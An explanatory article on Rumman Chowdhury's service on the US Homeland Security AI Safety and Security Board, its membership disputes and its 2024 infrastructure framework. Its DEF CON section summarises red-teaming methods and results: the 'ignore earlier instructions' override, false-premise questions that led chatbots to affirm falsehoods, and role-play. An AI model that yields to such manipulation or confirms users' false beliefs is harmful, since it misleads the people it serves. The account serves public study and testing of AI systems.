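# Rumman Chowdhury on the US Homeland Security AI Safety and Security Board

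## Chowdhury's earlier work and the creation of the board, 2023 to April 2024

On 26 April 2024 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) named Rumman Chowdhury, a data scientist who works on the social harms of AI systems, to its new Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board. She was then chief executive of Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that runs public tests of AI systems. The board's 22 members advised the Secretary of Homeland Security on AI in critical infrastructure, meaning the 16 sectors, such as energy, water, transport, finance and communications, whose failure would endanger the country. Chowdhury's fellow members included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Nvidia and Google's parent company, Alphabet. The board was terminated in March 2025.

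Then-Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas announced the board on a press call. According to The Record's *DHS announces AI safety board with OpenAI founder*, he said it would advise on how best to govern the deployment of AI across all 16 sectors. Under the full announcement, published in SecurityInfoWatch's *New DHS Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board tags public/private sectors* (2024), the board would start by giving infrastructure operators recommendations they could act on and creating a forum where DHS, operators and AI companies could share information about security risks. DHS planned a first meeting for early May and quarterly meetings after that. Morris (2024), reporting the same day, led with the technology executives, who were much better known than Chowdhury.

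### Chowdhury's career

Chowdhury (2023), in *Submitted Written Testimony*, to a committee of the House of Representatives, described herself as both a data scientist and a social scientist. She traced her start in the field to about seven years earlier, when the consulting firm Accenture asked her to build a global practice in "Responsible AI". (Her document bears the date 22 July 2023, but the official transcript, the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), puts the hearing on 22 June.)

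After Accenture, she founded and ran Parity, a company with a platform for auditing other firms' algorithms. She then became director of Twitter's META (machine learning ethics, transparency and accountability) team, which was unrelated to the company Meta. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's profile, *Rumman Chowdhury*, she led applied researchers and engineers who looked for harms caused by Twitter's own algorithms and tried to reduce them. She next co-founded Humane Intelligence with Jutta Williams.

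On 13 March 2024, six weeks before the DHS appointment, the State Department announced that Chowdhury would be one of that year's four US Science Envoys, according to the Dhaka Tribune's *Bangladeshi-origin Rumman Chowdhury named US science envoy for 2024* (2024). The other three, listed in Nextgov's *State selects 4 new Science Envoys* (2024), had expertise in fields such as nuclear engineering and oceanography; Chowdhury was the first envoy for AI. Envoys travel as private citizens and inform the government about opportunities for scientific cooperation abroad, according to Sensors and Systems, so the title did not make her a federal official.

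### Red-teaming and the DEF CON event

By 2024, much of Chowdhury's public reputation came from red-teaming, which means testing an AI system by trying to make it fail or cause harm. The practice comes from cybersecurity, where companies hire hackers to attack their systems privately before release. It entered federal policy in October 2023 with President Biden's Executive Order 14110 on AI. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) counts eight mentions of red-teaming in the order and quotes its definition, "a structured testing effort to find flaws".

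Chowdhury specialized in public red-teaming, in which members of the public or outside experts test a system as well as the developer's own staff. This is meant to widen coverage, because professional testers know a lot about attacks but may know little about how a chatbot handles, say, a question that depends on a particular culture or language. *Reality Check* (2025), a paper on AI evaluation, presents public testers as a complement to experts because they need no training in attack methods and find failures and unintended uses that experts may not think to look for.

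Humane Intelligence put this into practice in August 2023 at DEF CON, a large annual hacker conference in Las Vegas, where it organized the Generative Red Team Challenge with the nonprofit SeedAI and AI Village, a community of hackers and data scientists. According to the organizers' press release, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* (Business Wire), Sven Cattell of AI Village had designed the first prototype that March, and Chowdhury led the design of the challenges. Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Stability AI supplied language models. Microsoft also took part, and Scale AI built the testing platform. Mislove (2023), writing as an official of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said the office gave the organizers technical help with the design.

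Each contestant at DEF CON had 50 minutes at one of 156 laptops to attempt as many of 21 challenges as possible, presented in random order. Each challenge was to provoke a particular failure, such as getting the model to reveal a hidden credit card number, invent an ocean or a mountain range, or excuse forced child labor or similar abuses. Contestants who thought they had succeeded submitted the conversation, and independent judges decided whether to award points. The organizers based the challenges on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a White House statement of principles on matters such as privacy and discrimination. None of the challenges involved a power grid, a pipeline or a water plant. The one closest to the board's later subject was to persuade a model playing a systems administrator to grant access to a fictitious company's network. Chowdhury could carry over a way of testing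 from DEF CON to critical infrastructure, more than any findings about infrastructure.

Over two and a half days, 2,244 people took part, including 220 community college students and others whom the organizers had brought from 18 states. (CNAS's biography, *Dr. Rumman Chowdhury*, gives 4,000, but the lower figure is the organizers' own count of distinct users.) Participants held 17,469 conversations with the models. The organizers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, show 6,384 submissions, of which the judges accepted 2,702. That is 42 percent, but the slides give 45.39 percent, perhaps because the judges did not grade every submission.

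Success varied a great deal with the task, as ITPro Today reported when the full results came out in April 2024:

| What contestants tried to make the model do | Submissions judged successful |
|---|---|
| Get a calculation wrong | 76% |
| Invent a geographic feature | 61% |
| Misstate or invent a US law | 45% |
| Treat a majority and a minority group inconsistently | 40% |
| Call one group of people less valuable than another | 24% |
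| Excuse human rights violations | 20% |

A rate of 76 percent means that judges accepted 76 percent of the attempts that contestants chose to submit after trying to cause an error. An ordinary user would have seen wrong sums far less often. Across the whole event, judges accepted only about 15 submissions for every 100 conversations.

Telling a model to ignore its earlier instructions, a well-known trick, failed in all 580 attempts. Asking a question with a false premise worked much better. When one contestant asked about the economic effect of Qatar being the world's biggest iron producer, which it is not, the chatbot described Qatar as having large reserves of iron ore. Chowdhury concluded that companies and regulators should perhaps worry less about elaborate hacks and more about chatbots that confirm users' false beliefs. Sources differ on how well role-play worked. The report's summary,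 reproduced in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), lists requests to role-play or write a story among the most successful strategies, while ITPro Today says the chatbots mostly resisted well-known versions, such as playing an evil twin. Both may be right if the chatbots resisted only the familiar scripts.

Chowdhury and her four co-authors, who included employees of Google and Cohere, acknowledged the exercise's limits. The published conversations did not identify which company's model had produced them. Some companies had supplied research models with little safety training and others complete products with extra filters, so the data could not support a ranking. *What an Effort to Hack Chatbots Says About AI Safety* (2024) noted that the exercise covered only text, and reported the Humane Intelligence researchers' view that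 public red-teaming is no substitute for other measures. The rates describe chatbots from mid-2023, which their makers have since replaced.

Other organizers changed the format at DEF CON in 2024. Participants practiced reporting flaws in a single model instead of hunting for one-off prompts across many, according to the Georgetown research center CSET (2024). Humane Intelligence later ran a challenge with Singapore's government in November and December 2024, while Chowdhury sat on the board. More than 350 people in nine countries tested four models for stereotypes in English and regional languages, according to Singapore AISI's *IMDA's AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025).

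Chowdhury had also already worked with several of the companies on the board through the DEF CON event. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI had taken part in Las Vegas, and their chief executives became board members (in Google's case, the chief executive of its parent company). Arati Prabhakar, the White House science adviser, who had spent an hour at the event trying the challenges, also joined the board.

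### The order and the notice

Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023, covered red-teaming and critical infrastructure in neighboring sections. Section 4.2 required companies building the most powerful models to share their red-team results with the government. ITPro Today reported that Chowdhury welcomed this requirement but argued that public exercises add a wider range of perspectives than a typical professional team has.

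Section 4.3, on infrastructure, required regulators to assess the risks of AI in their sectors every year. It also required DHS to incorporate existing federal guidance on AI risk into the safety guidelines that operators use. In paragraph (a)(v), Biden instructed the Secretary to set up the board as an advisory committee of "AI experts from the private sector, academia, and government, as appropriate" (Federal Register, 2023). It was to advise on security, resilience and incident response where infrastructure uses AI. Unlike the four paragraphs before it, this one set no deadline, and DHS took just under six months to set up the board.

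DHS set out the board's terms in *Establishment of the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board* (2024), a notice that it filed on the day of the announcement and that the Federal Register scheduled for publication on 29 April. The board's duties extended "only to the submission of information, advice, and recommendations to the Secretary". The press announcement was looser and included advising infrastructure operators and the broader public. The notice allowed up to 35 members plus the Secretary, who chaired the board, chose its vice chair and had no vote. Members served two-year terms and could be reappointed up to twice, but the Secretary could remove them at any time, and their appointments would end if the board did.

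All members had to be representative members. *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*, a guide for Congress (Stuessy and Marchsteiner 2024), contrasts this category with special government employees, outsiders whom an agency takes on for temporary duties. Special government employees must use their own best judgment on the government's behalf, disclose their finances and deal with conflicts of interest. Representative members speak for an organization or an interest, and the government expects them to be biased, so agencies do not review them for conflicts of interest. Sam Altman could therefore speak for OpenAI and Chowdhury for Humane Intelligence without setting those interests aside. The category fits Prabhakar badly because she worked in the White House, and a representative is by definition not a government employee.

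### The exemption from open-meeting rules

A committee like this would ordinarily have fallen under the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA), the 1972 law on committees that advise the government. It requires an agency to announce each meeting at least 15 days ahead with a summary of the agenda, open meetings to the public as a rule, and make the committee's records available for inspection. The membership must also be "fairly balanced" in its points of view.

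Mayorkas exempted the board from FACA under section 871 of the Homeland Security Act, the provision Biden's order had told him to use. DHS twice gave the same reason, the "sensitive nature of the subject matter involved", without elaborating. The reason is plausible, because DHS wanted companies and operators to share what they knew about security risks, and a public discussion of weak points in the electricity supply would be useful to an attacker. But FACA already lets an agency close a meeting if the notice of the meeting says so. DHS could have closed only the sensitive sessions and kept the announcements, minutes and other records. With the full exemption, the public had no right under FACA to learn what any member had said, and had to rely mostly on what DHS and the members chose to disclose.

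The exemption also removed the legal duty of balance, although the Department of Homeland Security promised a "balanced membership" in its notice as a matter of policy. Section 871's one condition is that a Secretary who exempts a committee must publish a notice "identifying its purpose and membership". The April 2024 notice describes the kinds of people who could serve but names no one. The press announcement named the members. Whether describing categories of people is enough to identify a membership is at least arguable.

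### The 22 members

The published list divides as follows.

| Group | Members | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Heads of technology companies | Sam Altman (OpenAI), Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Jensen Huang (Nvidia), Arvind Krishna (IBM), Satya Nadella (Microsoft), Shantanu Narayen (Adobe), Sundar Pichai (Alphabet), Chuck Robbins (Cisco), Adam Selipsky (Amazon Web Services), Lisa Su (AMD) | 10 |
| Heads of other companies | Ed Bastian (Delta Air Lines), Vicki Hollub (Occidental Petroleum), Kathy Warden (Northrop Grumman) | 3 |
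| Public officials | Bruce Harrell (Mayor of Seattle), Wes Moore (Governor of Maryland), Arati Prabhakar (White House) | 3 |
| Civil society and academia | Rumman Chowdhury (Humane Intelligence), Alexandra Reeve Givens (Center for Democracy and Technology), Damon Hewitt (Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law), Fei-Fei Li (Stanford), Nicol Turner Lee (Brookings Institution), Maya Wiley (Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights) | 6 |

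Thirteen of the 22 members ran companies, and critics objected to that proportion that spring. The board was capped at 35 members, so Mayorkas could have changed the balance by filling the 13 open seats. DHS included civil rights groups, which Biden's order had not mentioned.

Some of these classifications are debatable. Northrop Grumman makes weapons and aircraft and could reasonably count as a technology company, which would make the split eleven and two. The "academia" category is small, since Li is the only member DHS listed under a university post.

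Chowdhury is the hardest member to categorize. DHS said it drew the board from technology companies, infrastructure operators, public officials, the civil rights community and academia, and she does not fit neatly into any of these groups. CNAS and most accounts from 2024 call Humane Intelligence a nonprofit. But in its August 2023 release on Business Wire, the organization offered "staff augmentation services for AI companies" that wanted their products reviewed before launch, and TechRepublic's *DEF CON Generative AI Hacking Challenge Explored Cutting Edge of Security Vulnerabilities* called it a policy and consulting firm. The CNAS biography also lists her as running Parity Consulting and an investment fund. Civil society still fits her seat best, because DHS appointed her as head of Humane Intelligence, whose best-known work was a public exercise. But unlike a civil rights lawyer's work,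 hers depended on access to the companies' models.

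## The dispute over the board's membership, April to June 2024

Within days of the announcement, some critics complained that the board had too many technology companies, and others that it had the wrong ones. Mayorkas answered part of this criticism on his 26 April press call.

### Companies advising on their own products

Timnit Gebru, who worked on AI ethics at Google until the company ousted her and later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, called the full list "hilarious" on LinkedIn and wrote, "Foxes guarding the hen house is an understatement." She especially criticized OpenAI's presence, according to Ars Technica's *Critics question tech-heavy lineup of new Homeland Security AI safety board* (2024), which the website Creative Collaboration reposted. Ars Technica quoted nothing from her about Chowdhury. Gebru was already suspicious of the industry a year earlier, when she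 compared AI to a gold rush, according to Pringle's *Ousted Google ethics executive sees A.I. as a 'gold rush'* (2023).

McKay, in *DHS Establishes AI Safety and Security Board with Industry Leaders*, wrote that executives might profit from the board's decisions and that this could lead to regulatory capture, in which an industry steers the officials whose job is to oversee it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) gives reasons to expect capture in AI particularly: the technology changes fast, companies know much more about it than regulators do, and a few firms hold most of the resources. DHS was short of AI expertise in April 2024, when it was still trying to hire its first 50 AI specialists and had 4,000 applications to get through.

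Mayorkas said he had been personally involved in choosing the members. According to ITPro's *Concerns raised over lack of open source representation*, he thought it "very important" to include the key developers of AI because of their experience and their power to shape the technology. Critics distrusted the companies for much the same reason. FedScoop's *DHS launches safety and security board focused on AI and critical infrastructure* reported that, when asked about criticism of Sam Altman, he said he had "no hesitation" about appointing him. None of his reported answers explained how DHS would recognize advice that mainly served a member's business.

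How much this matters depends on what the board could do. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that studies how government bodies work, argued in *Conflict of Interest Requirements for Federal Advisory Committees* (1989) that the conflict-of-interest standard for advisers should take account of their committee's role in government decisions. The board's role was modest. Its members could not license a model, fine a company or write a regulation, and Mayorkas was free to ignore their advice.

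*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) similarly argues that AI safety institutes, the government bodies that study and test advanced models, are better placed to work closely with companies because they leave regulation to other agencies, although capture by industry remains a concern. The argument only partly applies to the board, because an institute can employ scientists to check what a company tells it, while on the board the companies were themselves the advisers.

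Capture could also have happened without any regulatory power. The board's advice was meant for power companies, airlines and banks, which buy software and computing from firms like Microsoft and Amazon. Guidance that left most of the checking to the buyer, for instance, would have suited the sellers. Readers would have struggled to tell whether a seller had asked for such guidance, because the board was exempt from the rules on open meetings and records.

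### What counted as AI

Ars Technica also questioned whether the board's members would mean the same thing by "AI", a term that can refer to a chatbot, the software that regulates a nuclear reactor's temperature or the ghosts in Pac-Man.

The members' statements, which SecurityInfoWatch printed with the DHS announcement, partly support this. Ed Bastian of Delta wrote about scheduling crews and predicting turbulence. Arvind Krishna of IBM wrote about analyzing threats to stop cyberattacks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, meanwhile, were selling systems that generate text.

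The Department of Homeland Security wanted advice that was "specific, actionable, timely, and strategic", but specific advice is hard to write for such a mixture of systems. An airline can check a turbulence forecast against the weather that follows, whereas a chatbot's maintenance instructions should preferably be checked for invented steps before anyone follows them.

Still, this objection is weaker than the one about conflicts of interest. DHS had defined the board's subject by where AI is used, and an electricity company may well use several kinds of AI. Executives who disagree about what AI is can still discuss who should be responsible when a control room relies on a faulty system. Their disagreement was more likely to make the board's advice vague than to prevent discussion.

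### Open models and small companies

Meta had no seat, and neither did any of Elon Musk's companies. On 28 April Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote on X: "We were snubbed." Benzinga (2024) presented this as the reason for Mark Zuckerberg's absence, but LeCun's three words give no reason. (Benzinga also confused the board with the AI Safety Institute, a separate body.)

Mayorkas told reporters that he had deliberately left social media companies off the board. He described social media to FedScoop as "a discrete line of endeavor" outside the center of the board's work. FedScoop noted that social media is not technically among the 16 critical infrastructure sectors.

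This explanation works for X, which Musk owns. It works less well for Meta, which McKay called the leading provider of open AI models, and it does not cover Musk's AI company, xAI, or his carmaker, Tesla. Mayorkas also appointed the heads of Alphabet, which owns YouTube, and Microsoft, which owns LinkedIn. The Record reported that on the same call he gave the fake robocalls that imitated President Biden before the New Hampshire primary as a reason for having the board. He also talked about subtly altered videos and images, which most people would come across on social media.

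DailyAI wondered whether he had really excluded Meta and xAI because of their policy on open models. These are models whose developers publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that anyone can run or modify it. No evidence has emerged that this was his motive. Biden's White House had already left Zuckerberg out of a meeting on AI in May 2023 and Tesla out of an event on electric vehicles in August 2021, according to Fortune (2023), so the omissions were at least not new. (Invitations changed with the president: in March 2026 Donald Trump put Zuckerberg on a technology council and left out Musk and Altman, as Goldman (2026), in *Trump taps Zuckerberg, Huang, Ellison for tech advisory council*, reported.)

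Whatever the motive, developers of open models had grounds for concern. Joseph Thacker, a security researcher at the software company AppOmni, told ITPro that companies with closed models had a large conflict of interest, because they could recommend against open models for "safety reasons" and gain customers by doing so. He otherwise liked the idea of the board and expected it to help companies and infrastructure operators share what they knew.

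DailyAI went further and described all the models released by OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Alphabet as proprietary. This was an exaggeration because Google had published the weights of its Gemma models in February 2024. IBM, which also had a seat, had founded an alliance for open AI development with Meta a few months earlier. The board therefore included some supporters of open models, though none had committed as heavily to them as Meta.

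Two investors at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz extended the complaint to startups, which they call "little tech". In an op-ed published first in The Wall Street Journal and then on the firm's site, a16z, they noted that none of the board's 22 members represented a startup. They agreed that DHS should protect infrastructure from foreign adversaries, but accused large AI companies of supporting regulation to hold back competitors. Startups and hobbyists working on open models often cannot afford to comply with strict rules that a large company can. The investors cited as a precedent Microsoft, which used to question the security of open-source software and whose former chief executive, Steve Ballmer, called the Linux operating system "a cancer".

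The investors wrote that all the AI companies on the board publicly favored stronger regulation, but of the three executives they quoted as evidence, only Altman was a member. They also put the smallest organization on the board at around $1 billion in value, which seems implausible for Humane Intelligence, Chowdhury's nonprofit, and for the civil rights groups. The board did include small organizations, but no small company with an AI model to sell. The investors also had a financial interest, and disclosed that their firm had put billions of dollars into companies that sell to the Pentagon.

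A larger problem is that the op-ed is mostly about regulation, and the board could not regulate. Its argument works only if DHS or Congress would have turned the board's advice into rules. Thacker's version does not depend on new rules, because startups that build on open models would have lost business if the board had merely advised infrastructure operators to avoid those models. Mayorkas's reported answers dealt with social media companies and did not address startups. He could have given one of the empty seats to a startup or to a developer of open models.

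The critics shared a distrust of OpenAI, but the investors wanted more companies on the board. Adding another AI company would not have satisfied Gebru, because it would have given the board another member with a product to protect and made the conflict of interest she mocked slightly worse.

### The civil society seats

The board also had members who did not run companies. Mayorkas told reporters that it included "leaders in the civil rights, civil liberties, and privacy communities". One of them, Maya Wiley, heads the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of advocacy groups. She argued in the DHS announcement that any board with this mission needed "a civil rights perspective", because critical infrastructure helps determine whether people have equal access to information, goods and services.

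Her point is easy to miss if AI safety only means preventing breakdowns. An electricity company might use AI to decide which streets to reconnect first after a storm. The system could run without a fault and still leave poorer neighborhoods without power for longer, perhaps because it learned from records of where customers had complained most.

Wiley also warned about bias and hate speech online, which she said stoked fear and distrust in communities of color. This warning fits the board's remit less well, since Mayorkas had just set social media aside.

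Six of the 22 members, or 27 percent, came from civil society and academia. The DHS notice states that the Secretary could not vote, which implies that the members could. In a vote, the six would have lost to the 13 company heads. Even with all three public officials on their side, they would have had nine votes, three short of a majority. There was also no particular reason to expect the six to vote together. Fei-Fei Li is a computer scientist, Wiley runs a civil rights coalition, and Chowdhury tested AI systems with their makers' cooperation.

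But votes matter less on a board that only advises. One member could succeed by persuading Mayorkas, or by getting a sentence into a document that the companies were willing to sign. A little evidence suggests that the civil rights argument reached him. The day after the first meeting, in May, he said the board had heard that the civil rights implications of AI "really are part and parcel of safety", according to GovCIO Media's *DHS AI Board Sees Civil Rights as 'Part and Parcel'*. He did not say who had made the argument. He may already have believed it, since he had chosen several civil rights leaders for the board, so the remark is weak evidence that anyone changed his mind.

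Joining the board, rather than criticizing it from outside as Gebru did, meant a member could raise objections directly with Mayorkas and with the people who ran OpenAI and Microsoft. But members also lent the board some of their credibility, and would have had trouble proving in public that they had achieved anything by doing so. If the companies had got their way on everything, having six respected outsiders on the board would have made the result look more balanced than it was.

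Gebru took no such risk and could speak freely, but as an outsider she knew little about the board beyond its list of members, which was nearly all that DHS had published about it by the spring of 2024. This is probably one reason the dispute was mostly about who was on the board, with little discussion of what it should recommend.

Chowdhury had a stronger reason to join than most, because the board also included several of the executives who could open their models to public red-teaming.

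Members also remained free to criticize the department after joining. In March 2026, a year after the board ended, Wiley attacked the confirmation of Markwayne Mullin as Secretary of Homeland Security. In The Leadership Conference's *Civil Rights Remain at Risk Under New DHS Leadership* (2026), she called it a signal that the administration intended to speed up "the over-policing of our communities".

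## What Chowdhury argued and what the board produced, May 2024 to January 2025

Chowdhury's only known public statement about the board appeared in the DHS announcement of April 2024. She wrote that grappling with AI's implications for critical infrastructure was necessary to ensure "equitable and tangible benefits of this technology to all Americans", according to SecurityInfoWatch. She added that Humane Intelligence looked forward to taking part. She did not mention red-teaming or name a specific infrastructure sector.

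Dario Amodei and Arvind Krishna were more specific, and each wrote about his company's work. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had advocated safety tests for the most advanced AI models. Krishna, of IBM, wanted AI to help defend infrastructure against cyberattacks. Chowdhury was more concerned with who would benefit. Her statement was only two sentences in a press release, but the word "tangible" may also imply that an electricity company could fall short, even without an accident, if its AI made the supply no cheaper or more reliable.

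Chowdhury does not appear to have commented on the board in any interview, talk or article since, and it is not mentioned on *Conversations That Move AI Forward*, the page of her website that lists her past appearances and topics for future speeches. Her public arguments on other subjects are therefore the best guide to her views at the time, although there is no record of whether she repeated any of them to the board.

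### Independent evaluation

Chowdhury mainly argued that people outside AI companies should test the companies' systems. In December 2023, before she joined the board, she recommended to a House committee that trusted outside organizations get secure access to models so they could evaluate them (Chowdhury, 2023). She also wanted federal agencies' new chief AI officers to work with such organizations to make red-teaming a standard part of buying AI.

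She returned to the subject on 28 October 2024, six months into her term, in the keynote at an online workshop that Humane Intelligence organized with researchers from Stanford, MIT and Princeton. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) reports that she compared the period to a new Gilded Age, with great economic disruption and little protection for users and citizens. She complained that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". This can bias the results and makes them hard to compare, since each company chooses its own questions and conditions.

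Employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft spoke at the workshop, so joining the board evidently did not stop Chowdhury from publicly criticizing her fellow members' companies. Lama Ahmad of OpenAI replied in effect that the company already used outsiders, including a network of red-teamers and specialists in particular risks. But a company that recruits its own testers has some control over who examines its product and when.

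Chowdhury thought AI was harder to evaluate than ordinary software because AI systems are probabilistic and can give different answers to the same question. A tester who gets a dangerous answer may be unable to reproduce it, and a developer who blocks one wording cannot be sure the cause is gone. Other speakers at the workshop saw less of a difference. Casey Ellis, who founded the security company Bugcrowd, thought finding flaws in AI was very similar to finding them in software. Lauren McIlvenny of Carnegie Mellon University said that secure development practices would have prevented about half of the vulnerabilities she had seen in AI systems. Secure programming would do little, however, about a model that had learned a bias from its training data.

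Chowdhury did want to copy software security's legal protection for outside testers. Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council, an industry group, explained that the law makes some allowance for people who test software security but does not explicitly cover research into bias, discrimination or toxic output. A researcher who probed a chatbot for leaked passwords could therefore have more legal protection than one who probed it for racist answers, and much of Chowdhury's work was of the second kind.

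In ITU's *AI Governance Day*, a report on a 2024 event at the UN's telecommunications agency, she called red-teaming "an inexact science" and asked how many people should take part and how they would know when they had finished. She thought only more testing would answer these questions.

Chowdhury also wanted ordinary users to have some power over AI systems after release. In *Your right to repair AI systems*, a TED talk released as a podcast on 4 June, Chowdhury (2024) described farmers fighting for the right to repair their AI-powered tractors. She proposed that everyone should be able to report problems with AI systems, patch them or even retrain them for their own purposes. In infrastructure, this might appeal to a water company waiting for a supplier to fix a faulty model, but someone would have to test each altered copy again, and retraining could introduce new faults.

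### Public red-teaming in the fall of 2024

Humane Intelligence ran several public exercises while Chowdhury was on the board. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025), a short paper she co-wrote, describes three of them, including the Singapore challenge.

The first ran online in September and October 2024, in partnership with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops measurement methods and standards. Any adult living in the United States could enroll, and 457 people did. They attacked three language models in three scenarios, trying to get a meal planner to give harmful food advice, a travel adviser to make factual errors or nonsensical plans, and a film and television guide to reveal spoilers.

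Humane Intelligence chose testers from the 30 highest scorers for an event at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning and information security, on 24–26 October. A US government partner, not named in the paper, helped organize it. Two teams attacked office software from four owners who had applied to have their products tested. The teams tried to provoke failures in six categories of risk, then judged how useful the government's own guidance, NIST's list of generative AI risks, had been.

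Kennedy and colleagues gave two main reasons for involving the public. First, companies' own testers may be too alike, may know too much about the product, or may look only for the harms their employer has defined. Second, standard lists of harms are too general to fit every place where people use a system. Kennedy and colleagues added that most of the people able to run expert tests at scale work for AI labs, so a smaller firm that builds a product on a lab's model may simply trust that the model is safe.

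This last problem matters for infrastructure, since a power company is likely to buy AI from a supplier that did not train the underlying model. But the exercises were about meals, travel, television and office work. Bad advice about a substation is harder to recognize than a television spoiler, and may take an engineer to spot. Public red-teaming would probably work best on systems that customers use directly, such as a utility's chatbot. To test control-room systems, the organizers would have to recruit people who work in control rooms. The paper also gives no success rates, so it does not establish that the public found failures that companies' staff would have missed.

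These exercises focused on harms that users could already encounter, and Chowdhury's website covers similar topics, including bias, privacy, democracy and jobs. Amodei instead emphasized frontier systems, though a single outside test could cover both discriminatory answers and help with an attack on a pipeline.

### The board's meetings

The board first met on Monday, 6 May 2024. Mayorkas described the discussion the next day at the RSA Conference, a large cybersecurity event in San Francisco, where he made the "part and parcel" remark about civil rights that GovCIO Media reported. According to The Record's *Mayorkas*, several members had warned of the "potential perpetuation of implicit bias". He did not name them, and they could have included Chowdhury or any of the civil rights leaders.

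The warning was about the department's own use of AI, according to The Record. DHS used AI in dozens of ways, including to handle hurricane damage claims. The members had therefore gone beyond their role of advising on infrastructure companies, and Mayorkas seemed happy to repeat what they had said.

They also identified some more practical problems. Biometric Update's *DHS releases framework for the use of AI in critical infrastructure* lists a lack of common approaches to deploying AI, physical security flaws and a reluctance to share information within industries. Mayorkas said the board had started planning defenses against malicious uses of AI, and he thought its membership could help align different countries' rules.

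DHS had planned quarterly meetings, which would have meant about two more by January 2025. No public report of a later meeting has been found. The members must have had some contact after May, because DHS attributed its November framework to "considerable dialogue and debate among the Board". They could have held these discussions in full meetings, in smaller groups or through their staff, and the board's exemption from FACA meant DHS did not have to disclose which.

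### The framework

On 14 November 2024, DHS released the board's main product, a set of voluntary recommendations titled "Roles and Responsibilities Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure". DHS started from three kinds of vulnerability. To illustrate them, suppose a power company buys an AI tool to forecast the next day's electricity demand, so it can decide which power stations to run.

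- **Attacks using AI.** A criminal uses a chatbot to write a convincing email that tricks an employee into giving up a password. This could happen even if the company had no AI of its own.
- **Attacks targeting AI systems.** Someone tampers with the weather data that goes into the tool, and its forecasts come out too low.
- **Design and implementation failures.** The developer trained the tool mostly on mild winters, so it underestimates demand in a severe one. No attacker is involved.

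Tampered data or poor training could leave the company short of power on a cold evening. DHS divided the work of preventing such failures among five groups. The middle column below summarizes the recommendations in the department's announcement, published in Intelligence Community News' *DHS releases secure AI for critical infrastructure framework*, and the right-hand column applies them to the imaginary power company.

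| Group | Main recommendations | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud and computing providers | Vet suppliers, control access, protect data centers, monitor for unusual activity | Spot an intruder copying the forecasting data and alert the power company |
| AI developers | Build in security from the start; test for bias, failures and vulnerabilities; support independent assessment of higher-risk models | Test the tool on extreme weather before selling it, and let outsiders check the results |
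| Infrastructure owners and operators | Keep up cybersecurity, protect customer data, be open about using AI, monitor performance and share the results | Compare forecasts with actual demand and report large errors to the developer |
| Civil society | Help develop standards and research ways of evaluating AI in infrastructure | Study whether forecasts are less accurate for some neighborhoods |
| Public sector | Advance safety standards through laws and regulation, fund research, cooperate across governments | Clarify when the company must report a failure |

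The recommendations also fall into five areas of responsibility, listed by the law firm Morrison Foerster as securing environments, responsible model and system design, data governance, safe and secure deployment, and monitoring performance and impact. Jobs within an area differ by group. Defense One's *DHS releases guidance for AI in critical infrastructure* gives an example from the first area, in which a developer manages access to its models and data, while an operator secures its existing computer systems. The forecasting tool's developer would have to stop outsiders from altering the model, and the power company would have to keep them out of the computers that receive the forecasts.

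Dividing the work this way makes it harder for each party to assume another has done the checking, but their responsibilities can still overlap. If the forecast failed in a cold spell, the developer should have tested for cold weather and the company should have noticed the errors building up. Voluntary guidance does not determine which of them would pay for the damage.

### How the framework compares with Chowdhury's positions

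Several recommendations match what Chowdhury had argued publicly. DHS wanted developers to test for bias and to support independent assessment of models that pose heightened risks to infrastructure or its customers. It also gave civil society a role in writing standards and in research on evaluation, which is close to Humane Intelligence's main work.

She had asked for more than this. In 2023 she wanted outside evaluators to have secure access and legal protection. A developer can "support" an assessment while giving the assessors very little access. DHS did not mention legal protection or public red-teaming in its announcement, and Morrison Foerster included neither in its summary. Her proposal to make red-teaming a standard part of federal purchasing would have given suppliers a commercial reason to cooperate. The power company would have to negotiate for an independent assessment by itself,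 and a small company might have little bargaining power with a large AI developer.

The overlap is poor evidence that she influenced the text. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, DHS meant the framework to build on earlier federal documents, including the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and the White House's voluntary commitments from AI companies. The Blueprint already dealt with discrimination, and the 2023 commitments already included outside testing. Other members of the board also had reasons to want these provisions. Mayorkas thanked the members collectively and said each had "informed these guidelines with their own real-world experiences". He did not attribute any recommendation to Chowdhury or to anyone else.

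He did say that every member supported the result, according to Federal News Network's *DHS unveils 'practical' AI responsibilities for critical infrastructure*. That would include Chowdhury. (He put the membership at 23, one more than in April, so DHS may have added someone or he may have counted himself.) Members could support the framework for different reasons. Amodei, quoted by Biometric Update, picked out the parts on evaluating models' capabilities, security testing and secure internal systems as areas for "continued analysis and discussion", which is fairly cautious praise. Krishna was more enthusiastic, calling the framework "a powerful tool", according to IBM's *DHS*.

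### Voluntary guidance or binding rules

Mayorkas argued the framework had to be voluntary because AI was changing too fast for detailed instructions. He called it "descriptive and not prescriptive" and said DHS would revise it as the industry developed. He told reporters that industry had been "intensely engaged" in the drafting and had helped make the guidelines practical. Companies may be more willing to follow advice they helped write, and DHS could publish it without waiting for Congress.

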